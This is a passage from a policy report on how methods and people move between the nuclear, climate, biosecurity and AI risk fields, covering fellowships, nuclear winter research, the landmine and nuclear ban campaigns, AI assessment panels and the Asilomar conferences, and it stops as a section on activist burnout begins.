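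The attempt to hand over the fellowship is the most instructive of these failures. N Square had started as a pilot, so its staff and funders wanted established organisations to take over the parts of its work that had matured. They began with the fellowship, and asked colleagues with expertise in facilitation and organisational development to design and run it. This seems to have affected the fourth cohort. One participant called the meetings "therapeutic" but said that people could not apply what they produced to the problems they had identified at work.

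N Square concluded that running the fellowship took both knowledge of the nuclear field and skill in guiding a group, and that no nuclear organisation yet had enough of that skill. It also concluded that its staff had known many participants for years, so they could tell which ideas were promising and what people meant by them. N Square decided to work with partners in future but keep control of the design and facilitation.

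Both conclusions are plausible, but N Square was judging whether others could do its own job, based on a single trial with no outside evaluator. Its weak follow-up, which it admits was habitual, could explain much of the disappointment. If the conclusions are right, they raise a worse problem, because a programme that depends on a few people's friendships is hard to continue without those people.

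The last difficulties were structural. N Square always operated under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that holds a project's money and handles its legal and personnel work. This kept the team small but brought rules that limited how it could spend money. Fellows returned to employers who had no time or money for new methods. One respondent said it was hard to argue that the work should continue unless funders and leaders adopted it. N Square largely agreed, and admitted that it had fallen short in changing how organisations in the field operate.

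### The merger with Horizon 2045

The review left open whether N Square would merge, split up its programmes or become independent. Later in 2023, N Square announced that it would merge with Horizon 2045 on 1 January 2024. N Square's director said in *Interview with Erika Gregory (N Square)* (Kantor, 2023) that the combined project would take the Horizon 2045 name and study how nuclear dangers connect with other dangers. N Square had helped to found Horizon 2045 in 2019, with NTI and the Rhode Island School of Design. Horizon 2045 aims for a complete ban on nuclear weapons by 2045, a century after the first ones were built.

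Horizon 2045's teaching centres on two methods. The first is systems thinking, the study of how the parts of a problem affect one another. Learners use causal loop diagrams, in which arrows show how a change in one thing raises or lowers another. For example, if one country's fear leads it to build more missiles, its rival becomes more afraid and builds more too, which increases the first country's fear. Learners trace these loops and look for places to interrupt them. Horizon 2045 has used this method to draw a large map of the nuclear weapons system, including the beliefs that sustain it.

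The second method is foresight. Participants gather signs of economic, social, political, environmental and technological change, write several scenarios for the future, and use them to rehearse decisions. N Square had already tried this with the IAEA in 2022, when it and its partners led 35 people from 17 organisations in writing scenarios for 2057, the agency's centenary. They turned the results into cards that safeguards staff could use to write more scenarios.

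Gregory thinks these methods are particularly good for mixed groups. A funder had told her about a meeting of nuclear and peacebuilding specialists, which the funder considered the least effective she had ever paid for because the nuclear people talked only to one another. In a pilot that was under way in late 2023, Horizon 2045 tried to avoid this in four steps:

1. Widen the question. Nuclear specialists wanted to discuss the arms race with Russia and China. The organisers asked instead which international relationships would matter most by mid-century.
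2. Choose people for their curiosity as well as their expertise, after talking to each of them individually.
3. Begin with systems. Everyone describes, say, how rules and norms are changing in their own field, which gives them a common subject.
4. Move on to the future, where Gregory says nobody is more expert than anybody else.

The last claim goes too far, because a climate scientist knows much more than a treaty lawyer about sea levels in 2050, and a group that gives every guess the same weight would lose that knowledge. Still, a shared exercise may stop the most senior person from lecturing, which would help the youngest most. Gregory also says research supports groups that are either all alike or completely mixed, because slightly mixed groups split into factions. Wang and Soule's findings on protest groups are somewhat at odds with this, since tactics passed more easily between partners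 whose methods already overlapped.

### The Nuclear Futures Fellowship

Horizon 2045 now teaches early-career people mainly through a fellowship that it runs with Ploughshares. The eight fellows in the third cohort began with an intensive course in Washington in early August 2026. Ploughshares' *Nuclear Futures Fellows* describes the fellowship as a programme for both emerging and established leaders in the nuclear field. Fellows look for ways to change the field, write scenarios of a world free of the nuclear threat, and carry out a project.

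Maverick-Peter Seda, from the second cohort, is designing a Nuclear Justice Center for Kiribati, the Pacific country where Britain and the United States tested nuclear weapons between 1957 and 1962. He took from the intensive course the idea that scenarios "could empower and build advocacy". Foresight is usually used for planning, where people write several futures, including unpleasant ones, to find out which decisions would hold up in all of them. Advocates instead describe a good future so that people will work towards it. Both uses are legitimate, but a fellowship whose scenarios are all set in a world free of the nuclear threat gives less practice in planning.

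Declan Penrose, who ran BASIC's workshops for young nuclear specialists, was in the first cohort of fellows. Ploughshares says Penrose's fellowship project reached BASIC's whole network. The futures wheels and paired stories in BASIC's 2026 report may well draw on that project, in which case Penrose passed a method on to dozens of others.

But this probably doesn't count as exchange between fields. Of the nine fellows in 2025, eight came from organisations that work at least partly on nuclear matters, including the Los Alamos laboratory, NTI and the Arms Control Association. The ninth worked at a general strategic studies centre in the United Arab Emirates. Ploughshares says it wants fellows to become aware of other issues, but none of the nine came from an organisation devoted to biological threats or AI. The fellowship therefore mostly brings new methods into one field. If fellows draw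 a link from climate change to nuclear war on a systems map, probably nobody in the room will know enough climate science to challenge it.

Even N Square's earlier cohorts were mostly an exchange between professions rather than between fields of risk. A film-maker can help a nuclear analyst explain a danger but has no experience of managing a different one. N Square's original recruiting partners were unlikely to supply people with that experience, such as someone who has spent years on pandemic preparedness.

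### Training people where AI and nuclear risk meet

A narrower model starts from a problem that two fields already share. In December 2025 the Carnegie Corporation of New York awarded the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank in the San Francisco Bay Area, a two-year grant for a course on AI and nuclear policy. According to Carnegie's *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc*, most nuclear experts in universities and civil society don't understand AI well enough to judge its effects on deterrence or arms control. The course is for 25 to 30 people a year. IST's *IST Launches the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator* (2026) puts the grant at $400,000, or roughly $7,000 to $8,000 a person if it covers two full cohorts.

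Participants keep their jobs. They spend five days in the Bay Area with people who build AI systems, watch demonstrations of how the systems work and how engineers test them, and then attend monthly online seminars until December. They also work in small groups to produce policy tools on subjects such as early warning, verification and crisis communication. The idea is that people who have seen a model make mistakes will give better advice about whether to use one in a warning system.

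The programme wants people with at least seven to ten years' experience and some influence over policy, which excludes nearly everyone at the start of a career. More than 100 people applied for the first cohort. *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) lists the 26 who were chosen. Eighteen work for the US government, its armed forces or its nuclear laboratories, including four on the military's Joint Staff. Only four come from civilian universities, campaign groups, think tanks or philanthropy, although Carnegie had justified the grant by pointing to a lack of AI knowledge in civil society and academia. Choosing officials makes sense if the aim is to affect decisions soon, but it does little for the independent experts who are supposed to question those decisions.

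AI engineers also do most of the teaching, with nuclear specialists as their students, and no member of the first cohort works for an AI company. Jones argued that nuclear experts had something to offer the companies' safety teams. A course that admitted a few people from those teams would be a fair test of his argument.

### Eighteen months of workshops

Veterans of the Manhattan Project founded the Federation of American Scientists in 1945, and it has since taken on other subjects. The Federation's *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024) announced an 18-month project on AI and nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, funded the project and was the Federation's partner in it. The Federation's *AI x Global Risk Nexus Project* (2025) lists the memos from the project's workshops,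 the first of which covered nuclear command in June 2025. More than 300 people attended the workshops. The original plan was to finish with a global summit, but the project closed in May 2026 with a report and a gala in Washington for over 200 guests.

The report, Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), uses a formula from national security to put the different dangers in the same terms:

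$$\text{Risk} = \text{Threat} \times \text{Vulnerability} \times \text{Consequence}$$

Threat covers who might cause harm, what they intend and what they can do. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence covers the damage that follows. For a biological attack, the threat might be a group that uses an AI model to plan it, the vulnerability a company that sells DNA without checking orders, and the consequence an epidemic. A nuclear analyst and a biologist can both fill in the three terms and compare their answers.

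Because the formula multiplies its three terms, AI could change the risk a great deal even if it changed each term only moderately. Raising all three by half would more than triple the risk. But the formula works best when the terms can be estimated separately, and the Federation of American Scientists concedes that this may not be possible for very advanced AI. For example, poor supervision is a vulnerability, but it can also create the threat by causing people to lose control of a system.

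The Federation also sorts opinions about AI into three groups. Some people think it is overhyped, some think it is a powerful but normal technology, and others expect systems that could escape human control. Separating these views helps people at a mixed meeting find out whether a disagreement about policy is really about what AI will become. The report mainly follows the second and third views. Sceptics may suspect that the Future of Life Institute influenced the report, because the institute organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but the Federation says the report's views are its own.

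Its recommendations include "translation infrastructure" in government, which would include staff who understand the technology, reliable contacts with developers, and enough expertise to check a company's claims. The Accelerator trains some people who could become such staff. The workshops did less for newcomers, since they were for established experts and officials. The Federation of American Scientists did run a part-time *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* in the first half of 2025, which paid $5,000 and gave preference to early-career applicants. It asked fellows for about five hours a week and at least three pieces of work to advance a policy idea, but they all worked on AI.

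### A shared problem or a wide invitation?

A programme about one shared problem is easier to run well because the organisers know what to teach and participants don't need an analogy to see why it concerns them. Someone on the Joint Staff can use the Accelerator's lessons at work the following week, whereas N Square's fellows often had to persuade an employer that the methods were worth trying after the support for their project had ended. The narrower model seems the better choice for AI in nuclear command, where governments may make decisions within a few years.

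Its weakness is that the organisers have to know in advance which fields should meet. Nobody planning a course on AI and nuclear policy would have invited a company that taught blockchain or a professor of design. Wang found that protests spanning dissimilar movements tended to combine tactics in new ways, and N Square's looser invitation made such combinations more likely. But many of N Square's prototypes went nowhere, and the work took up nine months of participants' spare time.

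Neither model has done much to help young nuclear specialists learn from people working on climate change or pandemics. The Accelerator does not admit beginners, and the Nuclear Futures Fellowship admits them but places them among nuclear colleagues. Ploughshares could change that fairly cheaply by reserving two or three of its places for people from climate and biosecurity organisations. These people would need a reason to apply, such as a joint project on a danger both sides already work on, and someone to keep in touch with them afterwards.

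## Which methods have passed from one field to another?

Few of the programmes that mix young people from the four fields can point to a method taken from one field and used in another. Larger borrowings have happened, mostly without any such programme, and publicly enough to show who was responsible. Atmospheric scientists changed what people expected from a nuclear war. Disarmament campaigners reused the tactics of the landmine ban against nuclear weapons, and others then tried them on fossil fuels and autonomous weapons. Diplomats copied the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for AI, and AI researchers tried to imitate the biologists' 1975 Asilomar conference.

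### How smoke entered nuclear policy

Nuclear winter is the long period of cold and darkness that could follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. Until 1982, scientists studying how nuclear war would affect the atmosphere focused mostly on fallout and the ozone layer. That year, Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist who had measured smoke from burning vegetation in Brazil, and John Birks, an American chemist, worked out that forest fires after a nuclear war would fill the air with dark smoke. *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023) points out that Crutzen and Birks did not say whether the smoke would warm or cool the ground.

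In 1983, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan estimated how smoke from a nuclear war would affect the climate, drawing partly on knowledge of Mars. Knoblauch (2014), reviewing a history of the episode, traces Sagan's interest to the Mariner 9 spacecraft, which found Mars covered by a dust storm, and to the theory that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs. The Martian dust had warmed the air and cooled the surface. Turco and his colleagues applied the same idea to soot from burning cities and factories, as well as forests.

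Their central scenario was a war with 5,000 megatons of explosions. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) reports that land temperatures in this scenario fell to −20°C after about a month. Critics objected that the model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds to spread the smoke and no oceans to keep the land warm.

Other climate scientists soon supplied better models. According to Kurtulik, Alan Robock, then in his thirties, reused his model of volcanic particles in the atmosphere to study nuclear smoke. His results suggested that extra snow and sea ice would reflect sunlight and prolong the cold. Vladimir Alexandrov, a Soviet modeller, had access to American supercomputers through scientific exchanges that continued during the tension of the early 1980s (Pulitzer Center, *A Scientific Thaw During the Cold War*). He and a colleague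 ran the first three-dimensional simulation and also found severe cooling over land, even though their model included an ocean.

Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, ran an internal study in August 1983 after reading Crutzen and Birks. Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024) reports their estimate that some 6,300 warheads could cool the interiors of continents by up to 30°C. The laboratory's founder, Edward Teller, wanted to refute the nuclear winter hypothesis and criticised it in *Nature*, but conceded that nobody had ruled it out. The Livermore result is useful evidence because the laboratory had little reason to embarrass the people who paid for its weapons.

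### From fires to famine

To estimate the soot from a war, researchers multiply several quantities:

$$S = N \times A \times F \times b \times e \times r$$

Here $N$ is the number of weapons that start large fires, $A$ the area each one burns, $F$ the fuel in each square kilometre, $b$ the share of the fuel that burns, $e$ the soot from each tonne burned, and $r$ the share of the soot that rises above the rain clouds. Several studies set $A$ at 13 square kilometres, based on Hiroshima, and estimated $F$ from population density. Because the quantities are multiplied together, if the last five were each half of what a modeller assumed, the soot would be one thirty-second of the estimate.

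Rain washes out soot below the clouds within days or weeks. Nothing quickly removes soot that gets above the clouds, where the sun heats it and makes it rise further. Robock's group calculated in 2007 that about 37% of this soot would still be there after seven years. The soot blocks sunlight, which cools the land and reduces rainfall, so frosts shorten the growing season and harvests fail. How many people starve then depends on whether countries still trade food and what they feed to animals.

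Much of the present dispute is about $r$. Scouras and colleagues compare two studies that used the same climate model to simulate the same imagined war between India and Pakistan. Michael Mills and his co-authors found that the world would cool by about 1.1°C in the first year and by 1.6°C at worst. In 2018 a team from Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, found modest effects in the first few years and no nuclear winter, because in its simulation much less smoke rose high into the atmosphere. Robock and two colleagues replied that the fire simulated by the Los Alamos team was nothing like a burning city in South Asia. Livermore researchers then found more cooling than the Los Alamos team had, but it didn't last as long as in the Mills study.

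Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, says that university and civilian scientists mostly expect severe effects, while scientists at the weapons laboratories emphasise doubt. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in new weapons has influenced their scientists' judgement. That may well be true of some of them, but results from the Livermore laboratory in 1983 and 2020 don't fit the pattern very well. Several of the university scientists also have a preference, since they openly campaign to abolish nuclear weapons.

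*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, a June 2025 report by a committee of the US National Academies, reviewed existing research at the request of Congress and did no modelling of its own. It concluded that every step from the explosions to the economy adds uncertainty, so the estimates of famine deaths, which come last, are the most uncertain. The committee also thought that countries would probably use around half of their arsenals, whereas some earlier researchers had assumed they would use all of them.

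This matters for the figures in NEVER's handbook. Kinninmont and colleagues quote the estimate of 5 billion deaths from a war between Russia and the United States, and another of 2 billion from a war between India and Pakistan. The scientists who produced both figures in 2022 modelled how six different amounts of soot would affect climate, crops and fisheries. The table gives four of the six amounts.

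| War | Soot | Weapons | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 27 million tonnes | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India and Pakistan | 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

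The last column assumes that all international food trade stops, that each country gives its remaining food to as many people as it can keep alive, and that people eat half of the grain that now feeds livestock. In the smallest war, crops would yield only about 7% fewer calories, and the world could still feed everyone if countries shared. In the largest, crop production would fall by about 90%. That war involves 4,400 weapons, more than twice the 2,000 in the National Academies' largest scenario. So 5 billion is closer to a worst case than to a forecast, and the handbook gives the total without stating these assumptions.

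Newer studies have covered more places and kinds of harm. *Nuclear war at Ukraine–Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*, from the University of Exeter, uses a British climate model to estimate that a small nuclear war there would cool the Northern Hemisphere by about 1°C in the first year, and parts of Russia by around 5°C. Soot also destroys ozone, which lets in more ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war confined to India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia. Like earlier estimates, this one assumes soot totals of 5 and 150 million tonnes, so it can't show how much soot a war would produce.

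### Did leaders listen?

To change policy, Sagan hired a public relations firm, toured universities and appeared on television after *The Day After*, a drama about nuclear war that tens of millions of Americans watched. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Sagan (1983) also gave policymakers a target. He thought the world could avoid nuclear winter if all countries together kept their warheads below a threshold somewhere between 500 and 2,000. At the time they had tens of thousands.

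Robock and colleagues claim that the theory of nuclear winter helped end the arms race of the 1980s. They quote President Reagan, who in 1985 compared nuclear winter to a summer that a volcano ruined in the nineteenth century, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who called the findings "a great stimulus to us". Gorbachev's statement is their best evidence, but he made it about a decade after the event, when it made him look good.

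American officials studied nuclear winter, but this didn't change their minds about weapons. National Security Archive (2022) has published a 1984 military briefing that predicted "atmospheric trauma" and a 1988 government study that expected severe disruption to food supplies. Weinberger (1985), in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, told Congress that the Defense Department thought the findings only strengthened the case for deterrence. Reagan used them to justify his planned missile shield. Rueter and Kalil, in *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, describe the same pattern across the debate, with hawks using the theory to argue for more precise weapons and doves using it to argue for fewer.

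The Soviet side is harder to judge. In a secret assessment, *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter, December 1984* (available from The Black Vault), American analysts admitted that they did not know what Soviet leaders privately believed. Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, thinks the theory influenced debate in both countries. Soviet officials used it against Washington, but the Moscow dissident Vladimir Brodsky used it against them, and they put him on trial for "aggravated hooliganism". Another historian, Lawrence Badash, concluded that nuclear winter was plausible but had little effect on policy.

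The dates support Badash, at least for the United States. Von Hippel (2026) recalls in *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* that Reagan offered in November 1981 to cancel new missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own, and in May 1982 proposed cutting long-range warheads by at least a third. Sagan did not announce nuclear winter until October 1983. Von Hippel, a physicist who advised on arms control in those years, credits the two leaders and the mass protests, and does not mention nuclear winter. He did tell Retro Report that it had increased Gorbachev's concern, which seems a fair measure of its effect. Robock and colleagues go much further and suggest that awareness of nuclear winter explains why no country has used nuclear weapons since, although no country used them between 1945 and 1983 either, before the idea was known.

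Nuclear winter research had a more traceable effect thirty years later, on countries without nuclear weapons. Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences in 2013 and 2014 on the human consequences of nuclear war, and Robock or a colleague spoke about famine at each one. More than 100 governments sent diplomats, many of whom first learned there that a nuclear war on the other side of the world could starve their own people. In June 2017 Robock repeated the message at the United Nations, where governments were negotiating a treaty to ban nuclear weapons.

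### Banning a weapon before its owners agree

The campaigners at those conferences had taken their method from the landmine ban. Six organisations began the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. They collected evidence from surgeons and mine-clearance teams about what the mines did to farmers and children long after a war. Governments were already discussing landmines in Geneva, but under rules that let any one of them block a ban. So in October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing countries to return in little more than a year and sign a treaty without the rest. They signed it in December 1997, though the United States, Russia and China stayed out.

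The idea is to stigmatise a weapon first and win over its owners later. Once most countries have called it unacceptable, banks become reluctant to finance it, allies avoid joint operations that involve it, and officials who want to use it have to explain themselves. Something like this happened with anti-personnel mines. The United States never joined the treaty that bans them, yet its forces used hardly any after 1991. But it sent some to Ukraine in 2024, and in 2025 five countries that border Russia decided to leave the treaty. A stigma apparently weakens when a government thinks it may need the weapon.

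In 2005 Ron McCoy, a Malaysian obstetrician and former co-president of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, proposed a campaign against nuclear weapons explicitly modelled on the landmine campaign. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) started in Australia in 2007. Experienced staff also moved between the causes. Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash, who had worked on landmines and on the 2008 ban on cluster bombs, founded Article 36 in 2011. This small British organisation joined ICAN's steering group and argued for a treaty banning nuclear weapons even if no nuclear-armed state took part.

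Campaigners had to change the method in at least two ways. First, landmines were injuring people every week, whereas nuclear weapons had not been used in war since 1945. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki spoke at the conferences, and campaigners used famine models to show who would suffer in a future war. The campaign thus combined the two borrowed methods, and models that had failed to persuade the nuclear powers proved useful to other countries. Second, the landmine treaty could set deadlines for destroying stockpiles because many of the countries that owned them had joined. The nuclear treaty had to leave most details of dismantling and inspection to be settled if a nuclear-armed country wanted to join.

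The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons passed in July 2017 with 122 votes, and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) won that year's Nobel Peace Prize. By mid-2023, 68 countries had ratified the treaty. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has, and nobody has shown that any of them dismantled a warhead because of it. Supporters reply that stigma takes decades to work, while critics worry that it puts pressure only on democracies, where campaigners can operate freely. The critics' point is more serious for nuclear weapons, because disarming alone exposes a country in a way that giving up landmines does not.

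The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began publicly in 2013, shared even more people with earlier campaigns. Its first coordinator was Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who had worked on the landmine ban in the 1990s. Jody Williams, who shared the Nobel Prize with the landmine campaign, was another founder. Article 36 contributed the phrase "meaningful human control", which diplomats adopted as a test of which weapons are acceptable. The Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt, who had organised the 2014 nuclear conference in Vienna, organised one on autonomous weapons there ten years later. Beatrice Fihn, who led ICAN when it won the Nobel Prize, went on to run a fund for international law on high-tech weapons.

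An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding each time. It's much harder to ban than a mine because a software update could turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one, and an inspector looking at the drone would see no difference. Campaigners therefore ask for a ban on some autonomous weapons, such as those that target people, and rules about human control for others. They started before many armies owned such weapons, but that advantage is disappearing as drones in Ukraine become more autonomous. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014, also require consensus, the same rule that led Axworthy to negotiate the mine ban elsewhere.

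In 2018 Peter Newell, a political scientist, and Andrew Simms, an economist and campaigner, proposed a Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty, taking its name and structure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The promise not to spread nuclear weapons became an end to new coal, oil and gas projects, disarmament became the closure of existing ones, and access to peaceful nuclear technology became help with clean energy. The campaign's strategy is closer to that of the landmine ban, since campaigners began with small island states and hope that larger producers will follow. Colombia, a major coal exporter, joined the call for a treaty in 2023.

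Newell and Simms came from climate politics and seem to have learned about nuclear diplomacy from its history rather than by practising it. The borrowed name is slightly awkward because the nuclear treaty let five countries keep their weapons indefinitely while everyone else gave up the option, and poorer countries with undeveloped oilfields would be unlikely to welcome that bargain. Fossil fuels are also harder to stigmatise, because almost everyone uses them and some governments depend on the income. The campaign therefore talks about a gradual phase-out and money for exporters, which the landmine campaigners did not need.

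### A climate panel for AI

Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to tell them what the research showed. It does no research of its own. Volunteer scientists review published work, experts and governments comment on drafts, and government delegates then go through the summary line by line with the authors until they all accept it. Politicians and technology executives have proposed similar panels for AI. France and Canada announced one in 2018, though it became a looser partnership, and Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, both prominent in the AI industry, called for one in 2023.

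AI now has two versions of the IPCC. Countries at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023 agreed to support what became the International AI Safety Report, and the British government chose the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. The UN General Assembly created the other, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025, on the recommendation of an advisory body to the Secretary-General. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) describes the panel as aiming to be to AI what the IPCC is to global warming. The UN has also set up a similar panel on nuclear war, which the table includes.

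| Body | Who chooses the experts | Who approves the text | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | A bureau of scientists, which governments elect, from names that governments and observer organisations put forward | Governments, line by line for the summary | A full set of reports every five to eight years |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair and his team choose the writers; about 30 countries and several international bodies name advisers | The chair and the writers | About once a year, with short updates between |
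| UN panel on AI | The Secretary-General proposes 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them | The panel | Once a year |
| UN panel on nuclear war | The Secretary-General appoints 21 people | The panel | One report, due in 2027 |

The main change from the IPCC model is that governments don't approve the wording of the AI reports, which makes the AI bodies much faster. Bengio's group published an interim report six months after the summit and a full one in January 2025. By that autumn it was issuing short updates because even a year was too long to wait. The IPCC was also faster at first, finishing its first assessment in less than two years, but it slowed down as the research grew and governments realised how much depended on each sentence.

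Line-by-line approval also makes a summary harder to dismiss at the next negotiation, because governments have accepted every sentence. The AI bodies have given up this benefit. A government can freely ignore Bengio's report, since it never agreed to anything except perhaps to name an adviser. The UN panel is in between. Minkara notes that the General Assembly voted on the members, who serve until February 2029, so governments have endorsed the people, though not the conclusions. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* mentions that the list balances regions and sexes, as lists for UN bodies generally must.

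An AI panel that worked faster than the IPCC would still have trouble getting evidence. Thousands of independent scientists measure the climate and publish what they find, but AI companies hold much of the best information about their own models and decide what to release. A company may also replace a model before the panel has finished assessing it. The panel might therefore need a right to ask companies for data, which the IPCC has not needed.

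Claire Dennis, who moved from climate policy to AI through the Cambridge fellowship, is the only person discussed here who went through one of the mixed programmes. ERA now credits her with leading the "International Report on AI Safety" while she held a later research post at the Centre for the Governance of AI, before she joined Microsoft. Taken literally, this is wrong, because Bengio chaired the report, and Sören Mindermann and Daniel Privitera led the work on the first full edition. She may have led something connected with it.

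Dennis's documented contribution is smaller but quite relevant. In August 2024 she was the second author of a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper on how to organise scientific assessments of AI. She and her co-authors recommended two parallel processes, one under the UN that many countries would trust and an independent one that could move faster. Governments have ended up with roughly that arrangement. But by then the UN's advisers had already proposed an AI assessment modelled on those for climate, in December 2023, and Bengio's group had published its interim report. So Dennis helped to develop an idea that more senior people had brought over from climate.

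The nuclear panel may do more for its own field than a new set of simulations would. The United Nations says it last studied the effects of nuclear war in 1988, and the new panel's task ranges from climate and radiation to farming and the economy. Its members include Manvendra Dubey, a climate scientist at Los Alamos (New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact*). Ross complains that the weapons laboratories don't work with civilian scientists, but on this panel at least one laboratory researcher has to agree on a text with them. UNA-UK reports that 144 countries, including China, voted for the panel, while Britain, France and Russia voted against it. Those three could cite their votes if they also reject its conclusions.

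### From Asilomar to AI

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that can live in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a younger scientist who studied cancer viruses, persuaded him to wait, and compared the biologists' position to that of physicists before Hiroshima. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked the world's laboratories to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined together from different organisms), and almost everyone complied.

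About 150 people, mostly biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to resume paused experiments. They sorted experiments by risk and matched each level to precautions. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned this system into guidelines in 1976. Since the agency paid for much of the research, a laboratory that ignored the guidelines could lose its grants.

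People still disagree about what Asilomar achieved. Research resumed, nobody caused a disaster, and the guidelines became looser as experience showed that most experiments were safer than feared. Admirers consider this a model of responsible science. Critics say that the biologists protected their freedom by keeping legislators out, and that they left biological weapons and ethics off the agenda. Both views seem right to people in AI who admire Asilomar and want to imitate it, though they tend to remember the meeting and forget the agency that enforced its results.

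The AI version began in 2009, when Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist who also has a medical degree, brought a group of AI researchers to Asilomar, which he chose because of the 1975 meeting. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded, held a larger conference there. Participants discussed a long list of principles and kept the 23 that at least 90% of them supported. They include avoiding a race that sacrifices safety and keeping AI systems under human control. Several heads of leading AI companies signed the principles.

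The 2017 AI meeting took its location and the idea of researchers acting early from the 1975 biology meeting, but left out most of the method. Nobody stopped work in 2017, no funder made the principles a condition of its grants, and the principles did not sort experiments by risk. A company could sign them and carry on as before. Participants could hardly have copied the 1975 system in full, because private investors pay for most advanced AI, and no agency had the power over AI researchers that the National Institutes of Health had over biologists.

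Part of the biologists' method reached AI later, through a company's safety policy. In September 2023 Anthropic, an AI company whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, trained as a biophysicist, published a policy with "AI Safety Levels". These were loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes, which, like the 1976 guidelines, require stricter containment for more dangerous work. Anthropic had to change the method because a laboratory usually knows which microbe it is handling, while a developer has to test a new model to find out what it can do. In May 2025 the company applied its third level to a model because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. The levels are more practical than the 23 principles, but Anthropic writes them, does much of the testing and can revise the rules.

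About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference. They discussed biological weapons, which the first organisers had left out, and the use of AI in biology. They also discussed mirror life, meaning bacteria built from mirror images of the usual molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. A group of scientists had warned against making such bacteria two months earlier, and one of them had given up her own work towards making them. Like the first meeting, this one had no power to impose rules, and biology is now spread across far more countries and companies than in 1975.

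### Who did the carrying?

None of these four methods spread mainly through a young people's network. Established atmospheric scientists brought research on smoke into nuclear policy. Experienced campaigners and diplomats applied the landmine campaign's method to nuclear and autonomous weapons, and academics and campaigners adapted it for fossil fuels. Politicians, executives and UN advisers brought the climate panel model to AI, and Horvitz and Tegmark did the same with the Asilomar conference model. Joanna Macy's group method for facing despair, which passed from anti-nuclear groups to climate groups, did not spread mainly through a young people's network either.

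The comparison is a bit unfair to the networks. NEVER and BASIC's network date from the 2020s, after most of these borrowings had happened. Accounts of famous cases also tend to name famous people, so a junior researcher who suggested the idea in a meeting would probably not appear in the record. Even so, the networks' visible role has been to pass on results, as NEVER did with the famine figures. Dennis comes closest to being an exception.

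Some of the people who took a method from one field to another were young, or junior when they learned it. Fihn began in disarmament as an intern and was 31 when she took over ICAN. But she, Wareham, Moyes and Nash all learned how to run a treaty campaign by working on one for years, and then had an organisation that could pay them to use the method again. A young climate campaigner can learn at a monthly meeting that the landmine ban is worth studying, but would learn more about how Axworthy's officials and the campaigners got the treaty signed in fourteen months by working for someone who was there.

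## What makes people in these fields tire or lose hope?

Learning to run a treaty campaign takes years, and people can give up long before they finish. Some are exhausted, some are frightened, and some have decided that nothing they do will matter. Colleagues tend to call all three "burnout" or "doom", which makes it hard to tell why someone left.

### Four problems that people confuse

Burnout comes from work. According to VICE, the psychologist Herbert Freudenberger coined the term in 1974. Distress is the fear, grief or anger that people feel about the danger itself, whether or not they work on it. Fatalism is the belief that the outcome is settled, whatever one does. Loss of attention affects a whole public, which may stop discussing a danger that many people still fear.

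| Problem | Who has it | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Burnout | Workers and activists | Interviews, or questionnaires about exhaustion, cynicism and effectiveness |
| Distress | Anyone who knows about the danger | Ratings of emotions such as fear, sadness and anger |
| Fatalism | Anyone who knows about the danger | Agreement with statements such as "humanity is doomed" or "my actions make no difference" |
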